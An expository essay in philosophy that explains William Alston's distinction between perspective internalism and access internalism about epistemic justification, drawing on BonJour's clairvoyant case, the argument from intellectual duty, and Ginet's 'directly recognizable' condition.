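# Access Internalism and Perspective Internalism: Must a Reasoner's Justifying Reasons Be Accessible to It?

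## Justified belief, grounds and the meaning of "internal"

In epistemology, the study of knowledge and justified belief, internalism about justification is the view that whether a belief is justified depends only on what is internal to the person who holds it. Externalism is the view that justification can also depend on things outside the person, such as how often beliefs formed in the same way turn out to be true. The debate developed in the 1970s and 1980s from a dispute over whether someone can know something without having any argument for it.

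In 1986 the American philosopher William Alston pointed out that internalists were making two different demands under one name. Some required the justifier (whatever contributes to making a belief justified) to be something the subject, or believer, already knows or justifiably believes. Others required it to be something the subject could find by reflection. In *An Internalist Externalism* (1988), Alston rejected the first demand and kept a mild version of the second. His arguments rely on a few carefully defined notions.

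### Justification and knowledge

To call a belief justified is to evaluate it positively in relation to a particular aim. In Alston's *Concepts of Epistemic Justification* (1985), that aim is a large body of beliefs with many truths and few falsehoods. The body must be large because a person could otherwise achieve the aim by believing only what is obvious. A belief that keeps up someone's spirits may be good to have, but that does not help justify it.

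A justified belief can be false. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Epistemic Justification* gives the example of a physicist in the late 1700s who understood Newton's arguments and whose colleagues all accepted them. The physicist was plausibly justified in believing Newtonian physics, even though Einstein later showed it to be wrong.

A belief can be justified and true and still fall short of knowledge. Suppose a wall clock that has always kept good time reads three, so you believe it is three o'clock. The clock has stopped, but you happened to look at it at three o'clock, so your belief is true. Edmund Gettier published cases of this general kind in 1963, and they persuaded most epistemologists that knowledge is more than justified true belief.

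Whether knowledge needs justification at all is less settled. Alston (1998), in *Internalism and externalism in epistemology*, describes the doubts and cites Robert Nozick's account as one that does without it. For Nozick, a true belief is knowledge when it tracks the truth, meaning that the subject, using the same method, would not have believed the proposition if it had been false and would have believed it if it had been true. Since this definition does not include justification, a person can consistently be an externalist about knowledge and an internalist about justification. An example of somebody who knows something without any idea how she knows it therefore does not by itself refute internalism about justification.

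### Having a justification, using it and stating it

The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Internalism and Externalism in Epistemology* distinguishes propositional justification, which is having good reasons to believe something, from doxastic justification, which is believing it on the basis of those reasons. In its example, Mike Ditka, the former coach of the Chicago Bears, has excellent reasons to believe that the Bears will win the Super Bowl, since they have a superior defence and a fine running back, but he believes it out of wishful thinking. He therefore has propositional but not doxastic justification. Alvin Goldman (1979), in *What Is Justified Belief?*, makes nearly the same distinction with the terms "ex ante" and "ex post". Someone undecided about a claim can be justified ex ante in believing it if she could come to believe it in a good way from her present state of mind.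 Only a belief that she already holds can be justified ex post.

Alston accepts that both notions are in use and thinks the one that includes basing is richer. He imagines having excellent evidence that a colleague is trying to discredit him professionally, but believing it out of paranoia, so that he would have believed it just as firmly with no evidence. This is a faulty way of getting at the truth, however good the unused evidence is. On this view, someone with adequate grounds has the resources for a justified belief, whether or not they use them.

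The distinction matters for internalism because basing a belief on a reason involves a causal connection between the two, and people cannot in general discover by reflection what caused their beliefs. Many internalists therefore limit their thesis to propositional justification and treat basing as an extra condition that need not be internal. Alston's account is about beliefs people actually hold and the grounds on which they hold them, so an objection that works against one version may not work against the other.

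There is also a difference between the state of being justified in a belief and the act of justifying it, which people usually do when asked. If I see milk on the table, I am justified in believing it is there, even though I have done nothing to show that it is or that I am entitled to think so. According to *Concepts of Epistemic Justification*, most people are unable to show that their perceptual beliefs are justified, so if being justified required that ability, we would have far fewer justified beliefs than we suppose. Goldman likewise does not assume that a person with a justified belief can say what justifies it. So even if a believer could not defend her belief without access to her reasons, a further argument is needed to show that she must have that access to be justified.

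### What a ground is

Alston holds that a justified belief is a belief based on an adequate ground. The ground of a belief is what the subject relied on in forming it. If I believe that it rained last night because I believe that the streets are wet, my belief about the streets is the ground of my belief about the rain. If I believe that the streets are wet because of how they look, the ground of that belief is a visual experience.

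Alston allows only beliefs and experiences as grounds. In ordinary speech, a person would give a fact, such as that the streets are wet, as her reason for a belief. Alston instead uses "ground" for the psychological state, and says that this departs from common usage.

Basing involves causal dependence, but not every kind of causal dependence is basing. My belief about the rain depends causally on the state of my brain, but I did not base it on that state. Basing is easiest to explain in explicit inference, where I see that one thing supports another and believe accordingly. Many beliefs form in other ways. A small child may believe that the kitten is sick because it isn't running around as usual, though she probably has no belief about what supports what. I may believe that you are upset because of the way you look and act, without being able to pick out which features led me to believe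 it. Alston admits that he has no full analysis that covers all these cases, but he suggests that in each of them the ground guides the process that forms the belief. The process is "differentially sensitive" to the ground, so that the resulting belief is some function, possibly a very complicated one, of that input.

The suggestion has to account for cases in which two people seem to share a ground but only one of them is justified. Marshall Swain, commenting on a draft of Alston's paper, gave an example from logic. Smith and Jones both believe a proposition of the form "p or (p and q)", and both conclude that p. The inference is valid, since p is true whichever half of the disjunction is true. But Smith habitually infers p from anything of the form "p or q", so he would also conclude "it is raining" from "it is raining or it is snowing". Jones follows a valid pattern of inference, so only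 he seems justified.

Alston added a case from perception in which two people have exactly similar visual experiences of a collie, and both come to believe that a collie is in the room. One recognises the dog by features distinctive of collies, while the other would take any largish dog for a collie.

Swain concluded that a theory of justification must bring in facts about the subject beyond her grounds. Alston replied that the grounds themselves were different. He counts as a ground only those features of the input to the belief-forming process that were actually taken account of in forming the belief. The careful observer's ground is the dog's displaying certain collie-like features, and the careless observer's is its looking like a largish dog. Smith's ground is only that his premise was a disjunction with p as one half, while Jones's also includes the structure that makes the inference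 valid.

One can tell such grounds apart by asking what each person would have believed given a different input. If a German shepherd were in the room instead, the careless observer would still believe that he was looking at a collie, while the careful one would not. This test doesn't require either observer to know what he would have believed. Alston conceded in a note that his way of picking out grounds appeals to features of the process that formed the belief. A believer may be unable to observe such features in herself.

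### Adequacy and overriders

For Alston, a ground is adequate when it indicates strongly enough that the belief is true. Whether or not the subject thinks so, the objective probability that the belief is true, given the ground, must be very high, at least in the kinds of situation people typically find themselves in. A report in several newspapers that the home team won is a good ground for believing that it did, because beliefs based on such reports are generally true. Wanting the team to have won is a poor ground, because wishes of that kind do not generally lead to true beliefs. Alston did not claim to have a worked-out theory of this kind of probability and doubted that anyone had.

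When the ground is itself a belief, that belief must be justified too. Suppose I conclude that my neighbour is having a party because I believe there are a lot of cars around his house. However well cars indicate parties, that belief doesn't support my conclusion unless I have good reason to think the cars are there. Even then, some support is lost along the chain. For illustration, if my ground for believing the cars are there makes it 90 per cent likely that they are, and their presence makes a party 90 per cent likely, the chain guarantees only about an 81 per cent likelihood of a party (0.9 × 0.9). Alston assumes that the loss is usually small enough to ignore.

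An adequate ground gives a belief only prima facie justification, which stands unless something else the subject knows or justifiably believes removes it. Alston calls this an overrider. For example, a detective may have evidence that strongly supports the butler's guilt but forget other things she knows that tend to clear him. Her evidence as a whole does not support her belief, so it is not justified all things considered.

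An overrider can remove the support for a belief without being evidence that the belief is false. Goldman describes a man whose parents, whom he has every reason to trust, tell him that he had amnesia as a child and that his memories of that period are not real. The story is invented, and his memory is excellent. In Alston's retelling, the man still believes that he was given an electric train for his fifth birthday. His parents' story is not evidence that there was no train, but it removes the support that his apparent memory would otherwise give, so he is no longer justified in his belief.

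A subject's perspective is everything she knows or justifiably believes at a time. Overriders can come from anywhere in that perspective, including parts she is not thinking about, so whether a belief is justified all things considered never depends on its ground alone.

### Reliabilism and the regress

The standard externalist theory is reliabilism. Goldman's process reliabilism was the first reliabilist account of justification and remains the most widely discussed, according to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Reliabilist Epistemology*. It holds that a belief is justified if it results from a reliable process, meaning one that tends to produce true beliefs rather than false ones. Perception, memory and good reasoning are reliable, unlike wishful thinking and hunches. A good look at a mountain goat thirty yards away gives more justification than a glimpse of one in the distance,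 because beliefs formed from distant glimpses are more often wrong. The process need not be perfect, so a justified belief can be false. Reasoning cannot be expected to produce truths from false premises, so Goldman requires only that its conclusions be mostly true when its premises are. To deal with the case of the man and his parents, he adds that a belief is not justified if the believer had another reliable process available, such as making proper use of his evidence, that would have led him to give it up. Goldman says that a person may be unable to find out whether her belief is justified.

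Alston's view is close to this but differs over beliefs with no ground. If beliefs about tomorrow's weather just popped into someone's head, and an unknown mechanism made them reliably true, Alston would deny that they were justified, because the person would be basing them on nothing. Laurence BonJour's clairvoyant, Norman, is a famous case of this type. Alston therefore has an internalist requirement, that the belief have a ground, and an externalist one, that the ground in fact be a good indication that the belief is true.

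The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Internalist vs. Externalist Conceptions of Epistemic Justification* classes such a mixture as externalist, because strict internalism implies that two people who are exactly alike internally are justified in believing the same things. On Alston's account, two such people can differ in justification if they read the same match report, but one lives where newspapers print the real scores and the other lives where newspapers make them up.

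Theories of justification also disagree about whether some beliefs are justified without support from other beliefs. Alston, in *Level-Confusions in Epistemology* (1980), calls a belief mediately justified if what justifies it includes other justified beliefs of the same subject, and immediately justified if it does not. My belief that it rained is mediately justified by my belief about the streets, which may itself be immediately justified by how they look. If all justification were mediate, each justified belief would need another behind it, and so on without end. Foundationalists stop the regress with basic beliefs, which are immediately justified and support the rest. Coherentists deny that there are basic beliefs and hold that a belief is justified by fitting into a set of beliefs that support one another.

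### Three meanings of "internal"

According to *Concepts of Epistemic Justification*, "internal" can mean within what the subject already knows or justifiably believes, within her reach on reflection, or within her mind. The corresponding views are perspective internalism, access internalism and mentalism. Mentalism holds that justification depends only on the subject's mental states, whether or not she can access them. Gertler's *Internalism, Externalism, and Accessibilism* (2015) credits Richard Feldman and Earl Conee with observing in 2001 that epistemologists use "internalism" both for mentalism and for the view that justification is accessible. In 1985 Alston preferred the third, psychological sense and said that a person's grounds may not be directly accessible to her, since much belief formation seems to happen below consciousness. By 1988 he had added a weak access requirement.

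The three meanings of "internal" classify the same items differently. If someone sees a tree but has formed no belief about how it looks to her, its look is in her mind and accessible to her, but it is outside her perspective because it is not something she knows or believes. A justified belief that she has repressed is in her mind and her perspective but is not accessible to her. The subtle cues by which she recognises an acquaintance may be features of her experience that she could neither name nor find by thinking about it, in which case they are in her mind but are neither accessible to her nor part of her perspective. An argument that justifiers must be mental states therefore gives no reason to think that the subject can find them, nor would showing that she must be able to find them support the claim that she must already believe they are there.

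## Perspective internalism: only what the subject knows or justifiably believes can justify

In *Internalism and Externalism in Epistemology* (1986), Alston defined perspective internalism as the view that only what lies within the subject's perspective on the world can justify a belief. *Epistemic Justification as a Normative Concept* (Booth, 2005) quotes him as requiring that a justifier be "something that the subject knows, believes, or justifiably believes". In 1988, Alston dropped "believes" from this list, leaving only what the subject knows or justifiably believes.

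The requirement covers facts about the subject's own mind as well as facts about the world. The fact that the streets are wet can justify my belief that it rained only if I know or justifiably believe that they are wet. The fact that they look wet to me can justify my belief that they are wet only if I know or justifiably believe that they look wet to me. I needn't be thinking about any of this at the time. Alston used the name "consciousness internalism" for the stricter view that the subject must be conscious of the justifier.

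Internalists have sometimes failed to distinguish the perspective requirement from the access requirement. Feldman and Conee (2001), in *Internalism Defended*, quote a definition by BonJour on which everything a belief needs to be justified must be cognitively accessible to the believer, "internal to his cognitive perspective". The two requirements differ because people have access to many things they have formed no beliefs about, such as the feel of the shoes on their feet.

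### Beliefs, justified beliefs or knowledge

Alston's 1986 wording allows for perspectives of different sizes. The largest contains everything the subject believes, justified or not. Suppose a man believes on no evidence that his horoscope is accurate, and infers from it that he will soon come into money. Both beliefs are in this largest perspective, but the first doesn't justify the second, because an unjustified belief has no justification to pass on. A perspective internalist therefore has good reason to count only justified beliefs. *Deontologism and Internalism in Epistemology*, a dissertation that defends a duty-based account of justification, defines the view this way.

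Limiting a perspective to what the subject knows would be very strict. Under that limit, an eighteenth-century physicist who justifiably believed Newton's theory could not have used it to justify a prediction about a comet, because the theory is false and so he did not know it.

Timothy Williamson and others hold the related view that a person's evidence is exactly what she knows. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy labels this view E=K and compares Agnes, who knows that she has limbs, with a counterpart who is a brain in a vat and falsely believes that it has limbs. On this view, the fact that Agnes has limbs is part of her evidence. Her counterpart lacks such evidence and cannot discover this by reflection. What people know depends partly on the world around them, so a perspective made up of knowledge is internal only in a weak sense.

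The phrase "knows or justifiably believes" is not redundant for Alston, because he did not think all knowledge was justified belief. He held that being reliably produced, in a suitable sense, is enough to make a true belief knowledge. On his view, a fact can be in someone's perspective because she knows it, even if she has no justification for believing it.

### Norman the clairvoyant

The example that best supports perspective internalism is one BonJour published in 1980. Norman is a completely reliable clairvoyant about certain subjects, under conditions that usually hold. He has no evidence or reasons for or against thinking that clairvoyance is possible or that he has it. One day his clairvoyance leads him to believe, correctly, that the President is in New York City, though he has no evidence for or against this.

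BonJour aimed the example at externalist theories of knowledge. In the Stanford Encyclopedia's reconstruction, the argument goes as follows:

1. Externalist theories of knowledge imply that the external conditions that turn a belief into knowledge are also enough to justify it.
2. These theories imply that Norman's belief is knowledge.
3. So they imply that his belief is justified.
4. But his belief is not justified.
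5. So these theories are mistaken.

BonJour hoped readers would find the fourth step intuitive, but he also gave a reason for it. In a 1985 passage quoted in Plantinga's *Justification, Internalism, and Deontology*, he says that accepting a belief without good reason to think it true neglects the pursuit of truth and is "epistemically irresponsible". As far as Norman can tell, his belief about the President is only a hunch. Zalabardo, in *BonJour, Externalism and the Regress Problem*, objects that BonJour's arguments pose no real challenge to externalism because they rely on a highly questionable conception of rationality and responsibility.

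Perspective internalism explains the verdict on Norman well, since nothing he knows or justifiably believes bears on where the President is. If he had written down a hundred such hunches, checked them against the newspapers and found them all correct, he would seem justified in trusting his clairvoyance, even though it would be no more reliable than before. The only relevant change would be in what he knows about himself.

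Some externalists reply that Norman is justified after all, and they can cite a case from Amia Srinivasan in support. Nour, a young British woman of Arab descent, has dinner at the home of a white friend. The friend's father is polite and generous, but she leaves convinced that he is racist against Arabs. Thinking back, she can't find anything he did that would justify this belief. In fact he is racist, and she has unconsciously registered subtle cues in his behaviour. Srinivasan thinks that Nour knows he is racist and that her belief is justified. If so, perspective internalism is false, because the cues are not among the things that Nour knows or justifiably believes. It doesn't follow that Norman is justified, though, because Nour's belief is based on what she saw and heard, while Norman's seems to have no basis.

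Others reject the first premise. They can say that Norman knows where the President is without being justified in believing it. Some philosophers think such knowledge is possible because chicken-sexers reliably sort male chicks from female ones with no idea how they do it. Ernest Sosa and other externalists hold that justification requires the right internal conditions as well as external ones, so they can agree with BonJour about Norman. Norman's case therefore threatens only versions of externalism that have no internal conditions.

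Alston's theory is one of these mixtures, and it implies that Norman is unjustified because his belief has no ground. Alston suggested that attacks on externalism such as BonJour's are plausible largely because they fail to distinguish externalism about the ground from externalism about its adequacy. To separate the two, suppose that Norman has vivid visions of the President on a New York street, and that his visions are always accurate. He now has a ground that he can easily notice and that strongly indicates the truth, so his belief is prima facie justified on Alston's account. A perspective internalist who counts the accuracy of the visions among the things that justify the belief would say that Norman is still unjustified, since he doesn't know or justifiably believe that they are accurate. Readers who agree must explain how he differs from an ordinary person who trusts her eyes and has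 never gathered evidence that they are reliable. They also face a regress, because Norman's belief in the accuracy of his visions would need an adequate ground too.

Internalists also appeal to cases of massive deception. The encyclopedia article *Internalism versus Externalism* describes a victim of Descartes's evil deceiver whose internal perspective is exactly like yours. If you are justified in believing that there is a table in front of you, the argument goes, then so is he. This supports the idea that justification doesn't depend on the outside world, but it doesn't support restricting justifiers to what the subject knows or believes. The victim could share your visual experiences as well as your beliefs, and those experiences might justify his belief about the table.

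### The argument from duty

Alston concluded in 1986 that perspective internalism is unacceptable and lacks adequate support. The only support he could find for it came from the deontological conception of justification, on which a person is justified in a belief if she violates no intellectual duty by holding it, so that nobody could fairly blame her for it. In an example of Booth's, a man notices that his wife has been going to more dinner parties than usual and concludes that she is having an affair. His belief is unjustified because he has a duty not to form beliefs on such thin evidence.

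The argument from duty to perspective internalism relies on the principle that "ought" implies "can", meaning that people have a duty to do only what they are able to do. In outline:

1. A belief is justified if and only if the subject violates no intellectual duty in holding it.
2. Since "ought" implies "can", her duty can require her to take account only of what she is in a position to judge.
3. What she is in a position to judge depends only on what she already knows or justifiably believes.
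4. So only what she knows or justifiably believes can affect whether her belief is justified.

Much of how we treat other people fits this pattern. If a nurse checks the label on a bottle and gives the correct dose, but the manufacturer put the wrong drug in the bottle, we don't blame her, because she could only go by what she knew.

The third step is doubtful even if the rest is sound. A person forming a belief can rely on her experiences as well as her other beliefs, and she may be able to find out more by thinking. Carl Ginet's version of the argument has the same gap. Ginet says that people ought to withhold belief when they lack justification, so they must be able to. He argues that this requires being able to tell whether they have justification, and that they can always tell only if justification is directly recognisable. Alston objected to the last step because people find out many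 things indirectly, through reasons, and Ginet gives no argument that justification is different. Booth thinks that the rest of the argument still supports perspective internalism, since it requires the subject to be able to tell whether she has justification. But it doesn't establish perspective internalism as Alston defines it, because someone who is able to tell something may not yet know or believe it.

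Anthony Brueckner points out that the deontological conception doesn't specify what our intellectual duties are. One could say that people have a duty to hold only beliefs that come from a reliable mechanism, in which case they might fail in their duty without being able to tell. An internalist can answer that nobody has a duty that she is unable to recognise. Brueckner responds that a person may be able to do what she ought to do and yet, through no fault of her own, believe that she ought not to do it. He imagines someone who lacks information about his duty that he could get, but who is not to blame for lacking it. Booth finds this unconvincing, since we would normally blame someone for lacking relevant information that he was able to get.

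Booth raises a different objection, based on Plantinga's distinction between objective and subjective duty. My objective duty is what I really ought to do, and my subjective duty is what I take it to be, provided that I am not to blame for any mistake. Booth argues that people are to blame only when they fail in their subjective duty, and that meeting this duty is neither necessary nor sufficient for justification. The nurse did what she thought she ought to do, which excuses her, but giving the patient the wrong drug was still a mistake. Some externalists treat belief the same way, accepting that blame depends on what is internal to the subject but denying that a blameless belief must be justified.

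Even responsibility may depend on things no longer in the person's perspective. Suppose Sally believes that broccoli is healthy but has forgotten where she learned it. Her present state of mind could be the same whether her source was reputable or clearly disreputable, but Goldman and others think that if the source was disreputable, she doesn't hold the belief responsibly now. Feldman and Conee think she might be justified even then, because of the conscious quality of her recollection. Greco (1990), in *Internalism and epistemically responsible belief*, argues that perspective internalism is false and that linking justification to responsibility doesn't support it. He defends another form of internalism, on which a justified belief is roughly one that comes from using correct rules of reasoning.

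### Control over belief

Alston himself objects that the argument from duty assumes a control over belief that people do not have. If "ought" implies "can", I can have a duty to hold or give up a belief only if I am able to. But when I see a cup on a table, I can't believe that the table is empty just by deciding to, even for a large reward. If belief is never under this kind of control, people have no duties to believe or not to believe, and justification can't consist in fulfilling such duties.

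*How We Choose our Beliefs*, which favors the view that people choose what they believe, shows why control matters to perspective internalism. If justification requires us to choose our beliefs rightly, we must know the grounds on which we are choosing. This is a reason to require that grounds be within the subject's perspective. The reason disappears if beliefs simply form in response to evidence, because evidence can then produce beliefs whether or not the subject knows about it.

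The objection shows only that perspective internalism lacks this support, not that it is false. But defenders of the argument from duty will find it hard to answer, because they too rely on the principle that "ought" implies "can". They use it to show that duties extend only to what people can judge, while Alston uses it to show that duties do not extend to belief.

One possible answer is that people control their beliefs indirectly. They can decide to look for more evidence, consult an expert or check a calculation, and these decisions affect what they believe. Perhaps intellectual duties apply to such decisions. But then whether a belief is justified depends on how the person conducted her inquiry. Like Sally, she may remember nothing about it, so her justification could depend on facts outside her present perspective.

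Other philosophers deny that duties about belief require voluntary control. We say that people ought to have seen through an obvious swindle, although they never decided to believe the swindler. They may be answerable for the belief because they can respond to reasons, as people who form beliefs in the normal way can. This seems to me a better account of how we criticise beliefs, but it does little to help the perspective internalist. People can respond to reasons they have not identified, as Nour did at dinner, so being answerable for a belief doesn't require having its grounds in one's perspective.

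Booth defends the deontological conception in a more unusual way. Alston had also objected that a person can fulfil her intellectual duties and still form beliefs in a way that is poorly suited to reaching the truth. Booth answers both objections by denying that there are any specifically epistemic duties. What someone ought to believe depends, in his view, on all the reasons that apply to her, including moral and practical ones. He accepts that justification in the sense of fulfilled duty is therefore never distinctively epistemic. Because perspective internalism is a view about epistemic justification, this concession removes the first premise of the argument for it.

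Internalists can also argue for their view without appealing to duty, for example from the cases of massive deception. But those cases support mentalism, the form of internalism that Feldman and Conee defend, at least as well as they support perspective internalism. According to mentalism, a person's experiences can help justify her beliefs even if she has no beliefs about those experiences.

### Experience and the headache

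Alston's other objection is that perspective internalism prevents experience from justifying a belief immediately, meaning without help from other beliefs. This objection would apply even if we had complete control over what we believe.

Suppose I believe that I have a headache because I have one. It is hard to think of a better justified belief. On Alston's account, the headache is my ground for the belief, and an excellent one, since it so strongly indicates that the belief is true. But for a perspective internalist, the headache can justify my belief only if it is within my perspective, which requires that I already know or justifiably believe that I have a headache. The headache then can't be what makes this belief justified, because the belief must be justified before the headache can enter my perspective.

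Introducing another belief doesn't help. I might believe that I feel a throbbing behind my eyes and infer that I have a headache, but then the belief about the throbbing needs a justification, and the throbbing can't provide it any more than the headache could.

Perceptual beliefs raise the same difficulty. I usually form no belief about how a tree looks, so its look is outside my perspective and can't justify my belief that the tree is there. If I do form a belief about its look, that belief is in the same position as my belief about the headache.

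The broadest version of the view, which counts all beliefs, avoids the circle. On that version, the headache is within my perspective as soon as I believe I have it, whether or not that belief is justified. But this version also puts the horoscope back within my perspective.

The perspective internalist could also try to avoid the problem by relying on the word "knows" in Alston's definition, but the view would then no longer explain what is wrong with Norman's belief. If reliable production is enough for knowledge, I can know that I have a headache before anyone has settled whether I am justified in believing it, so the headache is within my perspective and can justify my belief. But Norman's belief that the President is in New York is also reliably produced, so he would know that the President is there, and that fact would be within his perspective and could justify his belief too.

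A coherentist can accept the conclusion that Alston found unacceptable. On this view only beliefs justify other beliefs, and my belief that I have a headache is justified by how well it fits with my other beliefs, such as that I slept badly, that I get headaches when I sleep badly, and that I am rarely wrong about such things. Coherentists defend this restriction by arguing that one belief can support another because what it represents as true makes the other likely to be true. A bare sensation doesn't represent anything as true, so it is unclear how it could support a belief in this way. If an experience does represent something as true, it seems to need justification itself.

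Alston can answer with his notion of adequacy, because a headache can make a belief objectively likely to be true without representing anything, much as smoke indicates fire. The coherentist account also has odd results in this case. A small child with a headache may have no beliefs about sleep or her own accuracy, but she is surely justified in believing that her head hurts. And if two adults have the same supporting beliefs but only one has a headache, coherentism implies that both are equally justified in believing that they have one.

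BonJour was a coherentist when he devised Norman, but as Zalabardo notes, he later accepted the doctrine of the given, on which experience can support beliefs directly. He still kept his arguments against externalism. Someone who agrees with him about Norman can therefore hold that experiences can justify beliefs, though by Alston's definition this is no longer perspective internalism. On this view, my headache could justify my belief because I can notice it, whether or not I already believe anything about it.

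## Access internalism: only what the subject can find on reflection can justify

In 1988 Alston defined access internalism as the view that a subject must have "cognitive access in some specially strong form" to whatever justifies their belief. People have this kind of access to their own headaches, so a headache can justify the belief that one has it.

An accessible justifier may still lie outside the subject's perspective. In an example from the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, a woman believes there is a tomato in front of her because she has an experience of something red and round. Suppose she hasn't yet formed a belief about how it looks to her. If someone asked, she would form one, and how it looks would then be within her perspective. But an access internalist can say that her belief about the tomato was already justified before anyone asked, when she had only the ability to answer.

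### What must be accessible, by what route and how readily

Some versions of access internalism require the subject to have access to everything that justifies her belief, and others only to part of it. Versions also differ over whether she must recognise a justifier as a justifier. Suppose a friend comes back from the park and tells you that geese have landed there. A weak version requires only that you be able to recall what your friend said, while a strong one also requires that you be able to realise that this is what justifies your belief. Kent Bach's version, which the encyclopedia quotes, requires awareness of what makes a belief justified "and why". This comes close to requiring people to see that their grounds are adequate, which is much harder.

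Access internalists usually say the subject must be able to find its justifying reasons by reflection, meaning introspection, memory and reasoning without new observation. Gibbons (2006) describes a version that mentions only introspection, on which two believers can't differ in justification unless they also differ in something that introspection could reveal to them. Every version needs some limit on how the subject can find its reasons, because internalists have in mind a special access to one's own reasons. Reading a psychologist's experimental results about which features of a face I respond to wouldn't count, since anybody else could read them too.

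Accounts differ on how easily the subject must be able to find the justifier. The usual answer, given in Alston's *Epistemic Desiderata* (1993), is that she can spot it just by raising the question. Roderick Chisholm said only that we can know, on any occasion, what our grounds are. The Stanford Encyclopedia's account is similarly undemanding, and allows the subject to reflect for a long time and to find different parts of her justification at different moments.

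### Ginet's "directly recognizable" condition

In 1975 Carl Ginet stated a demanding version of access internalism. It applies to any set of facts about a person's position that is just enough to justify her, at a given time, in being confident of something, so that she would not be justified if any one of them were missing. Every fact in the set must be "directly recognizable" to her at that time. This means that, if she has the concept of that sort of fact, she "needs at that time only to reflect clear-headedly" on whether it obtains in order to know that it does. The condition about concepts allows for people such as small children. A toddler who lacks the concept of a headache can't come to know that she has one, but her headache may still be directly recognizable in Ginet's sense.

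Headaches and the look of a wet street easily meet this condition. Alston gave two familiar cases that do not.

In one of them, I recognise the man in front of me as John Jones from subtle cues in his appearance, but I can't say what they are even after careful reflection. If my belief is justified, it is because my visual experience has those features. But I can't find out by reflection that it has them, so Ginet's condition implies that they can't be part of what justifies my belief.

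Ginet could reply that I am justified by the simpler fact that the man looks like Jones to me, which I can recognise immediately. But this reply makes justification too easy. The careful and careless observers of the collie could both truthfully report that the dog looks like a collie to them. They differ in the features they respond to, and the reply leaves those features out. Some internalists may be willing to call both justified, since neither can tell whether he is the careless one. Anyone who thinks that only the careful observer is justified can't use this reply.

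The proviso about concepts may also help with some cues. Perhaps I can't specify them because I lack concepts for them, and a portrait painter with the same experience could find them by reflection. But I have the concepts of a nose and a jaw, and I still can't say what about Jones's nose and jaw distinguishes him from his brother.

Alston's other case is the belief that Republicans are unlikely to be tough on big business. Someone may believe this on a wide range of evidence, such as years of speeches, votes and newspaper stories, and be unable to recall most of it however carefully she reflects. Each piece was easy to notice when she came across it. But Ginet requires the facts to be recognisable at the time when they justify her belief, so the ones she can no longer recall cannot justify it now.

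An access internalist might say that the person now has a different justification, which is that she remembers a few striking examples and has the impression that there were many more. The Stanford Encyclopedia considers a similar reply about the belief that Illinois was Abraham Lincoln's home state. Most people who believe this could work out, if asked, that they must have learned it at school. The encyclopedia objects that their belief was justified before they thought of this, so something else must have been justifying it. The access internalist can answer that the material for the argument was already available, and that her view requires only availability. This is a fair answer about what the person has reason to believe. It works less well for a theory like Alston's, on which a belief's justification depends on what it is actually based on, because the person formed her belief about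 Republicans from the whole body of evidence.

A more promising change is to require access to only part of the justification. The encyclopedia uses emergencies to argue for this. In an emergency, people instantly form many justified beliefs from many sights and sounds. Someone trying to avert a disaster is too busy to notice everything that justifies these beliefs, and it is unrealistic to expect her to recall it all afterwards. The encyclopedia therefore suggests that the subject need only be able to become aware of some essential justifier, one without which the rest would not be enough. My belief about Jones meets this condition, because I can easily tell that I am having a visual experience of a man's face, and I wouldn't be justified without that experience.

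The belief about Republicans is harder to fit in. Suppose the believer has a hundred equally strong pieces of evidence and any ten of them would be enough. Then no single piece is essential, because she would still have ninety-nine without it. The smallest essential part is a collection of ninety-one pieces, since taking away any fewer would leave at least ten. She would have to be able to recall ninety-one pieces, while someone who had only ten would have to recall just one, so having more evidence would make it harder to be justified. An internalist could avoid this by dropping the word "essential", but then remembering one trivial piece of evidence would be enough.

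### Must the subject actually be aware of the justifier?

Consciousness internalism requires the subject to be actually aware of the justifier, not just able to access it. Alston cites Paul Moser as a defender. The view is plausible for many perceptual beliefs. When you look at a tree in the park and believe it is there, you are probably also aware that you are seeing a tree.

Alston argues that the view leads to a regress:

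1. Suppose that condition C is enough to justify a belief. For example, C might be that the subject has a headache and bases her belief on it.
2. According to the awareness view, C is not enough by itself, because she must also be aware that C holds. Adding this gives a richer condition, C1.
3. C1 is not enough either, because she must be aware that C1 holds. Adding this gives C2.
4. The same applies to C2 and to every later condition in the series.

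It follows that nobody could ever finish stating a condition that is enough for justification, which Alston calls a "crushing disability".

Nobody could meet a single condition that contained the whole series, requiring the subject to satisfy C, be aware that she does, be aware of that awareness, and so on without end. People may sometimes be aware that they are aware of a headache, but they don't go on like this forever. In 1993 Alston similarly said in a note that human beings seem unable to be conscious of everything that goes into justifying a belief. An awareness that was also an awareness of itself would end the series at the first step, but the internalist would have to show that people have such awareness.

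Moser can instead treat awareness as a constraint on what may count as a sufficient condition for justification, without making it part of any such condition. In the example, the headache justifies the belief, and the subject's awareness of the headache only allows it to do so. Alston calls this a "shuttling evasion". He says that if a belief can't be justified unless the subject is aware of some condition, then that awareness is part of what is sufficient for justification, whatever the theorist calls it.

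Alston is right that a complete statement of the condition must mention the awareness. But this restarts the regress only if the subject has to be aware of everything in that statement. Moser could require her to be aware of whatever justifies her belief but deny that her awareness helps justify it. This distinction is reasonable. Someone needs the concept of a tomato to believe that there is a tomato in front of her, for example, but having that concept doesn't justify the belief. Alston needs a similar distinction, because he requires only the grounds to be accessible, not anything else necessary for justification.

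The distinction raises a problem for someone attracted to the awareness view. It lets the subject's awareness of her headache affect whether she is justified, even if she is unaware of that awareness. A defender of the view would then have to explain why being aware of the headache matters so much when being aware of that awareness doesn't matter at all.

Stored beliefs create a simpler problem for the awareness view. Someone who learned years ago that Illinois was Lincoln's home state is probably not aware now of how she learned it, or of the memory that preserves it. The Stanford Encyclopedia uses this example against the claim that knowledge requires actual awareness of its basis, and it also counts against the same claim about justification. At any moment people are attending to very few of the grounds of their beliefs, so the awareness view would leave them with very few justified beliefs.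 Requiring only access is less demanding, because people can be able to become aware of many grounds without using that ability.

Michael Bergmann later presented a dilemma that applies to access as well as to actual awareness. As *How Seemings Resolve Bergmann’s Dilemma for Internalism* explains, he asks whether the subject must conceive of the justifier as relevant to the truth or justification of her belief. If she must, he argues, a vicious regress follows. If she need not, she could be aware of something that indicates the truth and still be no better placed than Norman, because she wouldn't see that it was relevant to her belief. *Bergmann’s dilemma* argues in reply that some versions of each kind of requirement escape his objections.

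### Why justification might require access

Despite these difficulties, Alston thought that justification requires some kind of access. He found it incongruous that a person could be justified while having no capacity at all to find out what justifies her, and he believed that most people shared this intuition. He saw no way to derive the requirement from other parts of the concept of justification, so he tried to explain how it became part of the concept rather than prove it.

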